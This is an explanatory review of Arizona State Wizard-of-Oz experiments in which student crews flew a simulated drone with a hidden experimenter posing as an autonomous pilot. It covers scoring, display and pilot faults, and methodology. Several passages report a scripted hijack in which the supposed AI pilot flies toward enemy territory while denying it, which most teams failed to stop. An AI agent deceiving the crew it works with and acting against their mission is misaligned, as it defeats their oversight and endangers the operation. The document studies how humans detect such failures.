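# Wizard-of-Oz studies of drone crews facing automation failures, autonomy failures and a simulated hijack

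## The crew, its task and the experiments

In a series of experiments led from Arizona State University, pairs of volunteers served as navigator and photographer of a simulated drone and were told that its pilot was a computer agent. In the main experiment, the pilot was a trained experimenter following a script. The researchers made displays fail and had the pilot misunderstand its teammates. At the very end, they simulated a hijack by having the pilot fly toward enemy territory while denying it. *Understanding the Role of Trust in Human-Autonomy Teaming* (McNeese, Demir and colleagues, 2019) reports that about 65% of teams overcame the equipment faults and about as many overcame the pilot's ordinary mistakes, but only 41% stopped the hijack.

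The work belongs to human factors research, which studies how people and machines work together. A crew on the ground operates the drone, and the US Air Force and Navy paid for research on whether software could replace one crew member. The researchers used the Wizard-of-Oz method, in which a hidden person operates what participants believe is a machine. They chose it partly to avoid rebuilding the software for every research question and partly to control when it failed.

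### The ground station and its three roles

All the experiments used the same simulated task from the Cognitive Engineering Research on Team Tasks laboratory in Mesa, Arizona. Its designers modeled it on the ground control station of the Predator, a US Air Force drone. In *Synthetic Teammates as Team Players*, their final report to the Office of Naval Research, Cooke, Demir and McNeese (2016) count ten major studies of drone teams in the laboratory since 1997. In missions of up to 40 minutes, the team tries to take good photographs of as many ground targets as it can.

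The navigator plans the route and has the map and the details of every waypoint (a named point on the route), including any limits on airspeed and altitude. The pilot controls heading, altitude and airspeed. The photographer operates the camera and has a folder of sample pictures with the camera settings used to take them. The pilot and the photographer also each have a display showing the current and next waypoint and the time and distance to the target. The experimenters later blanked out these displays.

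No crew member can do the job alone. The photographer knows what altitude the camera needs, but the pilot controls the altitude and does not know a target's limits until the navigator sends them. The targets lie inside restricted operating zones, which the drone must enter and leave through set waypoints. Flying too close to a hazard waypoint lowers the score. An ordinary mission has 11 to 13 targets in five zones, and a busy one has 20 targets in seven.

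Team members can communicate only by typing. Cooke and colleagues moved the laboratory from headsets to text chat because the software pilot then under development handled text better than speech, and because real command centres were making the same change. They compared ten teams using voice with ten using chat. Chat recipients took 10.5 seconds on average to open a message, and scores rose as that delay shrank. The voice teams scored higher in every mission, but the difference was far from statistically significant.

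### One target, from information to feedback

Lematta's (2019) master's thesis on the main experiment, *Exploratory Team Cognition and Resilience in Human Agent Teaming*, reproduces the cheat sheets that the experimenters gave the navigator and the photographer. A reader can use the sample messages on these sheets to follow one target, H-area, from start to finish.

The navigator begins by sending the pilot everything about the next waypoint in one message: it is a target called H-area, airspeed must stay between 50 and 200 knots, altitude is unrestricted, and the effective radius is five miles. The drone counts as being at the target when it is within this radius, and the crew must take the photograph from inside it.

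The photographer then works out what the camera needs and asks the pilot to climb above 3,000 feet for H-area. The pilot can agree because the navigator sent no altitude limit. If the navigator had sent a ceiling of 2,500 feet, the pilot and photographer would have had to look for another combination of altitude and camera settings. The photographer can also ask the pilot to slow down, which helps when waypoints are close together.

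Once the drone is inside the five-mile circle, the photographer takes the picture, compares it with the sample and tells the other two whether it is good. If it is, the suggested wording on the cheat sheet is "Got the photo. Let's go." If it is bad, the photographer asks the pilot to go back. This report is easy to forget, and without it the pilot cannot tell whether to stay or leave.

The researchers call this order of events information, negotiation and feedback. Cooke and colleagues scored it by dividing the time from the navigator's information to the photographer's feedback by the time from the negotiation to the feedback. If the navigator sends the details at minute 0, the pilot and photographer settle the altitude at minute 2, and the photographer confirms the picture at minute 3, the score is 3 divided by 1, or 3. The score drops below 1 if the team works out of order, with the pilot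 and photographer settling the altitude before the navigator has sent the limits.

Timing matters within each step too. One cheat sheet has an example of why the navigator shouldn't split a message in two. The navigator announces that the next waypoint is an exit point named SEL. Before the navigator can add that SEL has no restrictions, the photographer, still thinking about H-area, tells the pilot to go above 3,000 feet. The pilot may now attach that altitude to SEL, and the navigator's second message adds to the confusion. A person might sort this out quickly, but the experimenters told participants to expect less of their teammates. The sheets include advice to write as if to someone whose first language is not English, and to avoid shorthand such as "R=5" for the radius.

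### What the authors mean by automation and autonomy

A human-autonomy team has at least one person and one artificial agent that has its own role and makes its own decisions. Demir, McNeese and Cooke (2019), in *The Evolution of Human-Autonomy Teams in Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems Operations*, add that the members depend on one another and coordinate over time to finish a shared task. McNeese and colleagues distinguish automation, which takes over a task as an assistant would when a person directs it to, from an autonomous agent, which chooses its own actions and works with its human teammates as a peer. They acknowledge that researchers disagree about whether any machine should be called autonomous, and use the term as a practical convention.

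All three team members in the main experiment were people, so by this definition they were not a human-autonomy team. The experiment studied how two people behave when led to believe they are in one. That is a fair thing to study, but any claim about real agents depends on how closely the script matched a real agent's behavior.

The same two words also label the failures, in a slightly different sense. An automation failure is an equipment fault, such as a lost display or a broken message link, while the pilot still behaves sensibly. An autonomy failure is a fault in the pilot's own understanding, anticipation or decisions. Johnson, Demir and colleagues (2021), in *The Impact of Training on Human–Autonomy Team Communications and Trust Calibration*, likewise distinguish failures of the aircraft's systems from failures of the agent. For example, it is an automation failure when the pilot's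 altitude reading vanishes and the pilot asks the photographer for it, even though the problem is at the pilot's seat. It is an autonomy failure when the pilot keeps asking for an altitude limit that the navigator has already sent. Because a blank screen is hardly automation in the everyday sense, readers can think of the two types as equipment faults and pilot faults with little loss of meaning.

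### Four experiments in order

The main experiment was the third of four. The names in the table are used from here on.

| Experiment | Teams | Missions | Who played the pilot | Failures and surprises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief study | 20 | 5 | An untrained participant, whom the experimenters described to half of the teams as a machine | Communication glitches, new targets, a target disguised as a hazard |
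| Programmed-pilot study | 30 | 5 | Ten teams each with a software pilot, an untrained participant and an expert experimenter | Occasional surprises, such as a new target |
| Ten-mission study | 22 | 10 | A trained experimenter imitating the software pilot | Automation failures, autonomy failures and one hijack |
| Training study | 30 | 5 | A trained experimenter, as in the ten-mission study | Automation failures and autonomy failures |

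In the belief study, Cooke and colleagues tested whether merely thinking that a teammate is a machine changes how people work. They recruited 23 teams of three, and 20 finished after hardware and software trouble stopped the others. The pilot in every team was a human volunteer who could type whatever seemed useful.

In the programmed-pilot study, the pilot was a real program that the Air Force Research Laboratory had built on ACT-R, a computer model of human memory, attention and skill. Teams with the programmed pilot had about the same mission scores as teams with an untrained human pilot, but they were slower at the targets. Both did worse than teams whose pilot was an expert experimenter who asked for and passed on information at the right moments. The programmed pilot could do its own job in routine conditions, but it was poor at detecting what its teammates needed. It sometimes stopped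 interacting with them altogether, and the researchers lost four mission scores as a result.

Surprises were a minor part of these first two experiments but the main subject of the ten-mission study. In that study, an experimenter played the pilot from a script, using a restricted vocabulary close to that of the programmed pilot. That study's results led to the training study, in which Johnson and colleagues first compared the three most effective and three least effective teams from an earlier experiment on the simulator, then designed two kinds of training and tested them against a control version.

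### The ten-mission study

McNeese and colleagues recruited 44 students, 21 men and 23 women aged 18 to 36, and paid them $10 an hour. They split the students into 22 pairs and assigned the roles of navigator and photographer at random. Each pair sat in one room, separated by a partition, and never met the experimenter who played the pilot from another room. Other experimenters watched from their own consoles, coded the messages as they came in, and could write to the team as "Intel", the intelligence staff of the simulated operation.

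Demir and colleagues report 40 participants in 20 teams for the same experiment. McNeese and colleagues left two teams out of part of their analysis, which would explain the difference. In Lematta's thesis the count drops to 19 teams because one team's messages from Mission 2 were missing. These differences don't change the broad picture, but with so few teams, each one accounts for between 4 and 5 percentage points in the hijack result.

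Each team attended two sessions of about seven hours each, one or two weeks apart. On the first day, participants went through a slide presentation of about half an hour and a half-hour practice mission, then flew Missions 1 to 4. They flew Missions 5 to 10 on the second day. Each mission lasted 40 minutes and was followed by a 15-minute break. Participants saw their own and their team's scores next to the high scores. With two sessions, the researchers could observe how trust and teamwork changed over longer than a single afternoon.

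Mission 1 had no failures and served as the baseline. From Mission 2 onward, every mission contained one automation failure and one autonomy failure, each tied to a particular target. In Mission 2, for example, the photographer's display failed at the second target and the pilot failed to understand its instructions at the fourth. Each kind of failure had three varieties. A team had met all six by the end of Mission 4, and the later missions repeated them in a changing order. The hijack came once, late in Mission 10. Each team therefore faced 19 failures: nine in the equipment, nine in the pilot, and the hijack. If a team did not solve a failure in time, the mission continued.

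Every team faced the same schedule, which makes the teams easy to compare. But no group flew ten missions without failures, and no group met the hijack early. An improvement from Mission 2 to Mission 9 could therefore reflect practice with failures or just practice with the simulator. According to Demir and colleagues, the last mission, which included the hijack, was also the only high-workload mission of the ten, while McNeese and colleagues and Lematta describe missions of 11 or 12 targets without mentioning an exception. If Demir and colleagues are right, the hijack came when the teams were busiest, with two other failures in the same 40 minutes.

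In addition to scores, the researchers logged every message with its time, rated the quality of teamwork at each target, and recorded heart rate, brain activity and facial expressions. Participants filled in a trust questionnaire at the end of each day.

### How the researchers scored a team

Three measures recur in the papers. The mission score covers a whole mission. A team starts with 1,000 points and loses points for time spent in warning and alarm states, for missed targets and for a low rate of good photographs per minute. McNeese and colleagues weighted the photograph rate most heavily. Even good teams finish far below 1,000. Lematta sorted the teams into three performance groups, whose mission scores averaged about 275, 303 and 381. In the programmed-pilot study, even the teams with an expert pilot averaged only 398, so a score near 400 is strong.

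Target processing efficiency covers a single target. It also starts at 1,000. The team loses one point for every second that the drone spends inside the target's effective radius, and another 200 if the photograph is bad or missing:

target processing efficiency = 1,000 − seconds inside the radius − 200 if there is no good photograph

If the drone spends 95 seconds within five miles of H-area and the photographer gets a good picture, the score is 1,000 − 95 = 905. Without a good picture, it is 705. The averages for Lematta's three groups were about 829, 898 and 904, so the middle and top groups scored nearly the same on this measure but differed clearly on the mission score.

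Under this formula, a team can score higher by giving up quickly than by persisting. A team that flies through in 30 seconds without a photograph gets 770 points, while one that stays for 250 seconds and takes the photograph gets 750.

The headline percentages come from the third measure, which is whether a team overcame a failure by completing the required recovery within a set time. The researchers scored this as 1 or 0. For an automation failure, the team had to share the missing information and take a good photograph within 400 seconds. For the hijack, one of the two participants had to report to Intel that the drone was off its route and heading for the enemy area. Demir and colleagues call this score "team situation awareness", and Lematta calls it "roadblock performance". The three groups in the thesis overcame on average about 1.1, 1.4 and 1.8 failures per mission, and most missions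 contained two. These differences are partly a result of the grouping, because the teams were grouped by their scores on the three measures.

A yes-or-no score is the same whether a team recovers after 60 seconds or 390. It can also rank teams differently from target processing efficiency. If a display fails, a team that spends 390 seconds inside the radius before it gets its photograph has overcome the failure and scores 610 for the target. A team that gives up after 60 seconds and flies on scores 740, although it has not overcome the failure. Something like this may have happened in the experiment, since McNeese and colleagues left two teams out of the grouping because they had high scores but had overcome few failures. Lematta gives other reasons for leaving out two teams: measurement error for one and extremely low performance for the other.

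## Why a person played the autonomous pilot

The Wizard-of-Oz method is named after the film's wizard, an ordinary man working machinery behind a curtain. Johnson and colleagues trace it to J. F. Kelley's 1984 paper on designing office software that people could address in everyday English. The method suits that kind of problem well because designers can learn what people type to a program before writing one that understands them.

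The Arizona researchers, by contrast, already had a working software pilot from the programmed-pilot study, so their reasons for replacing it with a person need a closer look.

### How the experimenters kept up the deception

In the training study, the introductory slides described the pilot as a "synthetic teammate", a computer program with limited language. Text chat helped hide that the pilot was a person, since a human voice from the pilot's room would have revealed it.

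The experimenter followed a script that set out what to type, when to type it and how to fly. In the training study's standard version, for instance, the pilot waited 60 seconds before asking for overdue information. Lematta describes the ten-mission script as a set of rules that left the pilot with several weaknesses as a teammate. The pilot did not confirm that it had understood a message, pick up subtle signs of how its teammates were doing, or anticipate what they would need.

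The restricted vocabulary came from the programmed pilot. The conference slides *Human-Autonomy Teaming* (Cooke, 2019) reproduce part of that pilot's chat, in which all three of its messages are questions of the same kind, such as "What is the next point after prk?" An experimenter can easily imitate these questions. It is probably harder to leave out the other things a person would naturally type, such as "roger" or "sorry, which one?"

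The cheat sheets for participants also date from when the pilot was a program. Cooke and colleagues wrote the original templates because the software could not handle the variety of English people used. One template includes a warning that the pilot is unlikely to recognize "haere" as H-area, especially as the misspelling looks so much like "here". The experimenter who played the pilot in the ten-mission study would have understood it immediately. The researchers kept the sheets anyway and told participants they would be useful because one teammate was synthetic. With a person as the pilot, the sheets served to make that story more believable and to keep messages in a form the script could answer.

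### The cost of a real agent

The researchers used a hidden person partly to avoid rebuilding software, which had taken a lot of work with the programmed pilot. According to Cooke, that program had 2,459 rules and 57,949 items in memory, making it the largest model anyone had built in ACT-R. The team originally planned to run it at an Air Force laboratory in Ohio and connect it to the simulator in Arizona, but because of firewalls they moved the hardware and software to Arizona. The simulator's old task software then caused so much trouble on the new machines that the researchers had it completely rewritten. The pilot still had difficulty with free text, and Cooke and colleagues say they resorted to templates because they were anxious to reach the deeper questions about teamwork.

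The detailed results of the programmed-pilot study show what they got for this effort.

| Average result | Programmed pilot | Untrained human pilot | Expert pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mission score | 293 | 249 | 398 |
| Pilot's individual score | 608 | 765 | 854 |
| Target processing efficiency | 820 | 866 | 939 |
| Rated quality of teamwork (1 to 5) | 2.25 | 2.26 | 3.17 |
| Status updates | 14.9 | 19.3 | 25.5 |

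The 44-point gap in mission score between the first two groups was not statistically significant. The pilot's individual score, which starts at 1,000 and falls with warnings, alarms and departures from the route, is more informative. In 120 test runs with simple software teammates, the programmed pilot had averaged 889, better than the human volunteers later managed. With people as teammates it averaged 608, and its scores were three times as spread out as those of the untrained humans. So the program could fly, but it struggled when it depended on people for information.

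Cooke and colleagues also found that crews with the programmed pilot sent fewer unprompted updates and repeated their requests more often. They take this as a sign of immature coordination, and add that these crews, unlike the others, did not cut down on questions about each other's status. That last point is less convincing because crews with the programmed pilot had little room to improve. They asked only 5.5 such questions in the first mission and 5.8 in the last, while crews with an untrained human pilot went from 14.2 to 7.4.

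The surprises, such as a new target in mid-mission, provide better evidence of a difference. Crews with the expert pilot had about four times the odds of dealing with a surprise as crews with an untrained pilot, and about seven times the odds of crews with the programmed pilot. In *Team situation awareness in human-autonomy teaming*, Grimm, Demir and colleagues used entropy to measure how much each crew changed its messages, its use of the controls and the aircraft's flight when conditions changed. Entropy rises with the number of different arrangements a system passes through in a given time. Crews with the programmed pilot were rigid in all three, while crews with the expert pilot changed the most and also coped best.

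The programmed pilot was an awkward tool for studying failures because it was hard to modify and its crews were already struggling before anyone added a fault. The effort of programming a pilot is a weaker reason for using a person in the ten-mission study, though, because the programmed pilot already existed and worked with the simulator. Some failures would not have required changes to its code. For example, if the chat system had withheld the navigator's message, the program would presumably have asked for the information again. Having a person play the pilot also took work, about 147 hours of acting for 22 teams each flying ten 40-minute missions.

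### Failures on a schedule

The better reason for having a person play the pilot is control. Cooke describes the simulated pilot as failing "in specific ways at specific times". The programmed pilot also had many failures, but the experimenters could not choose how or when they happened.

In *Evaluating sociotechnical dynamics in a simulated remotely-piloted aircraft system*, Gorman, Demir and colleagues (2019) analyzed four unplanned failures of the pilot, tracing how the messages, controls and aircraft reorganized afterward. These may be the same four missions in which the pilot stopped interacting with its crew and for which Cooke and colleagues lost the scores. Each of those missions was flown by a different team. One was a team's first mission, one a fourth and one a fifth. The report lists the other as Mission 7 of a five-mission experiment, presumably a misprint. Four such cases can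 illustrate what happens when an agent breaks down, but a researcher can't use them to learn why some teams recover and others don't, because no two teams faced the same breakdown at the same stage of practice.

The script solved most of this problem, but a failure attached to the third target still started only if the team reached that target. Johnson and colleagues say they used trial runs to choose the timing and duration of failures, to maximize the chance that every team would meet each one without overlap. In the programmed-pilot study, where the surprises also depended on the aircraft's position, the weaker crews triggered fewer of them.

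The belief study included several communication glitches in which a message didn't get through. Teams mostly didn't notice them, since people using chat are used to waiting for an answer, and the researchers decided not to report their measure of how teams responded.

A person playing the pilot could also be inconsistent. When the simulated pilot failed to understand something, its teammates had to keep sending accurate information "until it understands", in the words of Johnson and colleagues. The experimenter had understood the first time, so the script, or the experimenter applying it, determined when a message was good enough, which affected whether the team recovered in time. Neither Lematta nor Johnson and colleagues report checking how closely the experimenter kept to the script from one team to the next. An experimenter who felt sorry for a struggling pair could have accepted a vague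 message a little early without meaning to. There is no sign that this happened, but a program would have removed the possibility.

### Designing an agent by acting it out

A third argument for the method, from Cooke, is that it lets concerns about teamwork drive the development of an autonomous agent. Engineers usually build the agent first and find out afterward how people work with it. With a hidden person playing the agent, researchers can try out one that nobody has built yet and pass on what they learn.

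Earlier in the project, people played the pilot first and the software came later. Cooke and colleagues gave the chat logs from their experiments to the Air Force laboratory, which used them as samples of the language that its software pilot would have to understand. They also say that the belief study informed the software pilot's design.

The script in the ten-mission study copied an autonomous pilot that already existed, including its limitations, and the study's most direct product was a training program for humans. So although the argument about unbuilt agents is a good one for the method in general, it explains little about this experiment.

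It applies better to the group's work on rescue robots. Cooke describes a simulation built in the game Minecraft in which a hidden experimenter plays a robot that searches a collapsed building and reports by text to a human rescuer outside. In a later experiment by Cohen and others, set in a collapsed hotel, the robot handled basic navigation itself and a trained experimenter controlled the rest. This division makes sense when one part of the agent is easy to program and another is not. The drone's pilot could have worked the same way, with software flying between waypoints and a person handling the chat.

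### What the word "machine" does to a crew

If people treat a teammate differently just because they are told it is a machine, a hidden person can elicit at least part of the behavior that a real agent would. The belief study tested this by telling the pilot's teammates in half of the crews that the human pilot was a machine. The pilots did not know what their teammates had been told, so any effect had to begin with the teammates' expectations.

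*The Evolution of Human-Autonomy Teams in Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems Operations* reports that crews who believed the pilot was a machine planned less, made more suggestions and processed targets less efficiently. Their communication was also more predictable. The researchers measured this by recording whether each team member had sent a message in each minute, then calculating how much of the repetition in this record formed longer sequences. Scores range from 0% for a record that never repeats to 100% for one that repeats perfectly. Of the paper's two example teams, the one with the supposed machine scored 77.6% and the other 46%. The researchers conclude that merely believing the pilot was not human made it harder for teams to plan and to anticipate each other's needs.

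The earlier report by Cooke and colleagues, on the same 20 teams, gives much less support for this conclusion. Average mission scores were nearly identical, about 256 for the crews with a supposed machine and 259 for the others. The crews with a supposed machine made more suggestions, 696 against 511, but the p-value for the overall difference was 0.45, so a gap this large would be quite ordinary if the label had no effect. Cooke and colleagues rely instead on a pattern across missions with a p-value of 0.108, which they call significant "at the .11 level", although the usual threshold is 0.05. They found no significant effect on some behaviors, including planning. Their test of how predictable the communication was, which used a different version of the analysis, also found no significant difference.

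The 2019 paper summarizes other analyses of the experiment and lists its findings as significant at the 0.05 level. There may be good reasons for the discrepancy, such as a better way of handling repeated missions, but effects that appear in some analyses and not others are weak evidence with only ten teams in each group. The result for target processing efficiency is harder to judge because Cooke and colleagues did not report scores for individual targets.

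The clearest effects in the earlier report were on attitudes. Navigators and photographers who thought the pilot was a machine agreed more strongly that it was a good team member (p = 0.003) and that they would like to work with it again (p = 0.002). They also reported a lower workload by the last mission. Perhaps they expected little from a computer and were pleasantly surprised by one that typed like a person.

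The two accounts also disagree about the comparison group. According to Cooke and colleagues, the experimenters told these crews that their pilot was located elsewhere, but according to the 2019 paper, all three members signed their consent forms together and saw each other. If the 2019 paper is right, the two groups differed in more than the pilot's label, because only the comparison group had met its pilot. People might well plan more with somebody they have just met, whatever they think about computers. The experiment could not then separate the effect of the label from the effect of the missing introduction.

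### Whether participants believed it

At the end of the belief study, the experimenters asked participants whether they had ever suspected that the pilot was human. Of the 20 navigators and photographers who had worked with the supposed machine, 90% said yes, which would be 18 people.

Cooke and colleagues reasonably consider the question leading. Someone who hears it can guess the answer, and "at any time" includes a passing doubt in the first five minutes. They add that the label must have had some effect, because the groups behaved differently. That argument depends on how solid the differences are, and the most solid is in the ratings of the pilot. An open question, such as asking participants to describe their pilot, would have been more informative.

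The figure probably overstates the problem for the ten-mission study. Participants in the belief study had good reason to be suspicious because the pilot chatted like a person. In the ten-mission study, the simulated pilot asked stock questions and never confirmed that it had understood, as many people would expect of a limited computer program. This is only a guess, because Lematta lists perceptions of the synthetic agent as a topic of the final questionnaire but doesn't report the answers. Johnson and colleagues report no check for the training study.

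The researchers recorded whether participants treated the pilot as a person. They coded a message as human-like if it called the pilot "him" or "her", included a "please", or asked what the pilot could see or feel. They coded it as object-like if it used "it" or gave a bare command. Demir, Chiou and Cooke compared these messages and questionnaire answers with trust in the pilot and with how well teams handled errors. The codes do not measure whether participants believed the pilot was a machine, because many people say "please" to things they know are machines, and someone who has seen through the deception may still play along and write "it".

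Disbelief would matter most when the pilot behaved strangely. A participant who had guessed that an experimenter was flying might have treated a sudden change of course as part of the test and reported it faster, or might have dismissed it because no real aircraft was in danger. Without knowing which participants believed the pilot was autonomous, the researchers can't say which way disbelief would have changed the results.

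### How closely the script matched a real agent

The programmed pilot provides a rough check on whether the scripted faults were realistic. Some clearly were, since the programmed pilot failed to understand ambiguous or cryptic messages, sometimes to the point of malfunctioning, and the simulated pilot likewise misunderstood its teammates. But the programmed pilot's best-documented failure was silence, even when its teammates sent well-structured messages in good time. None of the three ordinary pilot faults in the ten-mission script was like this. The simulated pilot kept asking for information, used wrong settings or flew on too early, all of which gave its crew more clues than silence would. The recovery rates in the ten-mission study may therefore not apply to the kind of breakdown the laboratory had seen in the programmed pilot.

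Johnson and colleagues acknowledge that agents differ so much that results from one are hard to generalize, and that the division between faults in the equipment and faults in the pilot may not hold elsewhere. They also note that their pilot did not learn, although some real agents do. The lack of learning matters more over ten missions than over one, because a participant who has explained the same thing to the pilot in Missions 2 and 6 may reasonably conclude that explaining is pointless. An agent that improved with each correction would give the crew a reason to keep explaining, but if it changed in unexpected ways, their earlier experience with it could mislead them.

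The crews were also stand-ins, students with about an hour of training. Cooke's reply, in effect, is that a simulated task brings the context of real work into the laboratory, and that teams in this simulator reliably reach their best level after four 40-minute missions. That is a fair answer to the worry that the students were too confused by the controls to show anything about teamwork, but it doesn't make them equivalent to a military crew. Professionals have procedures for lost communications, a chain of command, and long experience of what a normal flight looks like. They might recover from failures more often, or they might be so used to a reliable system that they notice trouble later. We can't tell which is right from a student sample.

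The researchers used conventional ethical safeguards for lying to participants. An institutional review board approved the experiments, participants gave their consent, and the experimenters debriefed them afterward. The lie was fairly harmless, since nobody lost money or faced danger because of it. But it carried a scientific risk, because the researchers recruited repeatedly from the same university and a former participant could have told future ones about the lie.

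### Experiments with a real automated pilot

Other researchers have used a real automated pilot instead of a hidden person. In *Towards Safe Collaboration Between Autonomous Pilots and Human Crews*, Agbeyibor, Ruia and colleagues at the Georgia Institute of Technology recruited 28 people to work with one in a flight simulator. Each participant played an intelligence analyst looking for armed enemy ships among fishing and cargo vessels. Flying within range of an enemy ship's weapons damaged the aircraft.

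The pilot had two modes. In the simpler one, it followed a fixed search pattern, and the analyst had to steer it away from enemy ships by setting new waypoints. In the other, it avoided the ships itself. It treated each ship's weapons range as a forbidden zone and looked for the flight command closest to the planned one that would keep the aircraft out of every zone. When there were many ships on the map, this mode reduced damage, but missions took longer.

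Sometimes there was no such command, because the zones overlapped or the ships were closing in. The software then gave no warning, and the aircraft flew on into enemy range. It was damaged unless the analyst noticed and took over. This failure resembled the simulated hijack, but it was unscripted and involved no false messages. Participants who experienced it said in interviews that they trusted the pilot less afterward.

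Agbeyibor and colleagues studied real failures, which a script cannot provide. But only some of their participants experienced one, at moments nobody had chosen, whereas a script let the Arizona researchers control who experienced a failure and when. Agbeyibor and colleagues also gave the trust questionnaire after the last flight, so they could report that people said their trust had fallen, but they had no earlier rating to compare it with. Their check on whether analysts were following the situation has a flaw that better planning could have avoided. On the busier flights, 70.3% answered correctly with the simpler pilot and 44.4% with the one that avoided ships, but they were answering different questions. One was how many red targets had appeared, and the other was which quarter of the search area had the fewest ships.

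Two participants thought the pilot was pursuing its own goals or trying to suggest something to them through the way it flew. The pilot was ordinary navigation software, so when participants treat a pilot as if it had intentions, that does not prove that they have detected a human behind it.

The Georgia experiments also suggest that changing a real agent does not have to be slow. Agbeyibor's (2024) slides on the project describe a design with 27 participants and four pilot modes, including one in which the user could ask for suggestions to improve the search pattern. But this pilot's task was easier than that of the one in Arizona, because its human partner gave instructions by placing waypoints on a map. It did not have to interpret typed English, which had been very difficult for the ACT-R program.

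Language models have since made that part far easier. A current model would have no difficulty with "haere", and a laboratory could connect one to the pilot's chat window while conventional software flew the aircraft. The laboratory could still produce the failures on schedule. For example, if the chat system withheld one of the navigator's messages, the model would lack the altitude limit and have to ask for it, and nobody would have to act or lie about who was flying. A hidden person is therefore probably no longer necessary for most of the pilot faults in the ten-mission study.

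Using a language model as the pilot would lose some of the advantages of a script. A model words its messages differently for each team and makes its own mistakes, which researchers would have to separate from the planned ones. In the hijack, every team should receive the same false messages, so prepared texts would be safer than a model's improvisation. The students in Arizona also wrote carefully to a pilot they believed had poor English. A model would write fluently, and people may be slower to suspect a misunderstanding when the pilot does so.

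## Automation failures and autonomy failures

Apart from the hijack, every problem the experimenters introduced in the ten-mission study was a fault in either the equipment (an automation failure) or the pilot (an autonomy failure). Johnson and colleagues count mistakes in both interpreting and applying a message as autonomy failures. For example, it is an autonomy failure if the pilot understands an altitude limit but uses it for the wrong target.

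One way to tell an automation failure from an autonomy failure is to ask whether an expert human pilot would have the same problem. An expert would also have to ask for a reading that had vanished from the screen (an automation failure), but would not need to be told the same altitude limit three times (an autonomy failure).

### Cases near the boundary

The navigator and photographer could not see the pilot's screens, so they had to judge failures from the pilot's messages and the aircraft's movements. A question about altitude could indicate an automation failure or an autonomy failure. If the pilot asks for the current altitude, its display has probably failed, which is an automation failure. If it asks for the altitude limit at a target a minute after the navigator sent that limit, it has probably failed to understand the message, which is an autonomy failure. A navigator in a hurry could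 easily confuse the two questions and send the current altitude when the pilot needs the limit.

In the training study, the experimenters cut the link that carried the photographer's messages to the pilot. To the navigator, the pilot could seem to be ignoring the photographer. This counts as an automation failure because the pilot never received the messages and so could not act on them. The photographer had better evidence than the navigator because an error message appeared at every attempt to write to the pilot.

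A misunderstanding can also start with the crew. If the pilot misinterprets the split message about SEL from the cheat sheet, the mistake is by definition an autonomy failure, even though the navigator helped cause it and a person might have made the same mistake. The experimenters avoided this problem by having the pilot deliberately misunderstand clear messages. With a real agent, it would often be hard to tell who was at fault for a misunderstanding.

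The training study's hybrid failure deliberately combined two faults. The pilot lost sight of its altitude and airspeed, and it also left the target before the photographer could take a good picture. The early departure was a separate mistake, because the pilot could still see its distance from the target and didn't need altitude or airspeed to know when to leave.

In the hybrid failure, the crew had to send the missing readings and call the pilot back. If they only sent the readings, the aircraft flew away from the target at a known altitude. If they only called the pilot back, the aircraft could arrive at the wrong height for the camera. Johnson and colleagues left the hybrid failure out of their comparison of automation and autonomy failures, which was sensible because a yes-or-no score can't show which part a crew failed to handle. They count the hijack as an autonomy failure, while McNeese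 and colleagues put it in a category of its own.

### Display failures in the ten-mission study

In *Dynamical Measurement of Team Resilience*, Grimm, Gorman and colleagues describe each failure in the ten-mission study. Three of them affected displays.

In the mildest failure, the photographer went 300 seconds without the names of the current and next waypoints, the remaining time, the distance and bearing to the target, and the aircraft's deviation from its course. The camera still worked, but the photographer could not tell when the aircraft was close enough to use it. The pilot and navigator still had this information on their own displays and saw no sign that anything was wrong, so the photographer had to alert them.

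In the pilot's partial display failure, the pilot lost its altitude and airspeed readings for 420 seconds and had to ask for them. The photographer could read both on screen. Grimm and colleagues add that the pilot could not enter a new altitude or airspeed either, which the other descriptions don't mention. This would make the task quite different, because a crew that was too low for its photograph could not climb, and the photographer would have had to find camera settings to suit the current altitude.

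The pilot's full display failure also lasted 420 seconds and took away the remaining time, distance and bearing as well. The pilot did not know the aircraft's altitude, speed or distance from the target and had to get them from both teammates. The pilot needed repeated updates because an aircraft at 150 knots covers two and a half nautical miles a minute, so a distance reading soon goes out of date.

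The sources differ on how long crews had to recover. McNeese and colleagues give a limit of 400 seconds, which matches neither the photographer's failure (300 seconds) nor the pilot's (420 seconds). If both sets of figures are right, the photographer's display came back 100 seconds before the deadline, so a crew could have waited for it, taken the picture and received credit for overcoming the failure.

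### Sending information around a broken display

In normal flight, crew members don't need to send each other the altitude or the distance to the target, because everyone has them on screen. As Lematta explains, crews overcame display failures by exchanging status information they did not routinely share. They had to work out who still had the missing numbers and get those numbers to the person who needed them.

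In this invented example, the photographer's display goes blank as the aircraft flies toward H-area, which the crew must photograph from within five miles. Twenty seconds later, the photographer writes to the navigator, "My display is blank. How far is H-area?" The navigator replies that it is 7 miles away and, a minute later, writes unprompted that the distance is now 4.5 miles. The photographer takes the picture, checks it and tells the pilot to move on, less than two minutes after the display went blank and while it is still blank.

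The photographer's question is an example of pulling information (asking a teammate for it), and the navigator's second message is an example of pushing it (sending it unasked). The crew could have managed with pulling alone, but the photographer would have had to keep asking while preparing the camera.

The crew had an easier start when the pilot's display failed, because the simulated pilot still behaved sensibly and asked for the information it was missing. The others could recover by answering, and they had model messages to use. Both of their cheat sheets included wording for reporting the aircraft's current distance, bearing, altitude and airspeed, which a crew would rarely need unless somebody's display had failed.

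### Pilot failures in the ten-mission study

The three autonomy failures each lasted 420 seconds. In the complete misunderstanding failure, the pilot kept asking for information that a teammate had already sent. The crew could see the repeated question in their chat windows. To recover, the person who had the information, usually the navigator, had to notice that this was abnormal and resend the correct altitude and airspeed for the target.

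An early departure was a failure of anticipation. The pilot turned toward the next target before the photographer had time to take a good picture. The pilot did not announce a problem, but the crew could see the distance to the target growing on their displays. Either crew member could then tell the pilot to go back.

The navigator depended on the photographer to know that anything was wrong. An aircraft leaving a target looks the same whether or not the photographer has the picture, so to catch the mistake, the navigator had to notice that no "Got the photo" message had arrived. The photographer knew the photo was missing but might be looking at the camera settings as the aircraft left. The longer the delay, the farther the aircraft had to fly back.

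In a partial misunderstanding, the pilot took in the messages but got the altitude or airspeed wrong. It might keep adjusting its altitude for a different target, for example. Grimm and colleagues say the photographer had to repeat the correct information until the pilot changed its settings. Johnson and colleagues, describing the same failure in the training study, say both teammates had to do this. The pilot might not ask the crew any questions during this failure, so they had to compare the altitude on their screens with the altitude they had asked for.

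The most important practical difference between the two kinds of failure is probably how easily the crew could notice them. Each display failure was obvious to the person whose screen went blank, who was either a participant or a pilot who would ask for help. Of the three pilot failures, only the complete misunderstanding came with a message. In the other two, the crew had to realize for themselves that the pilot was doing something wrong.

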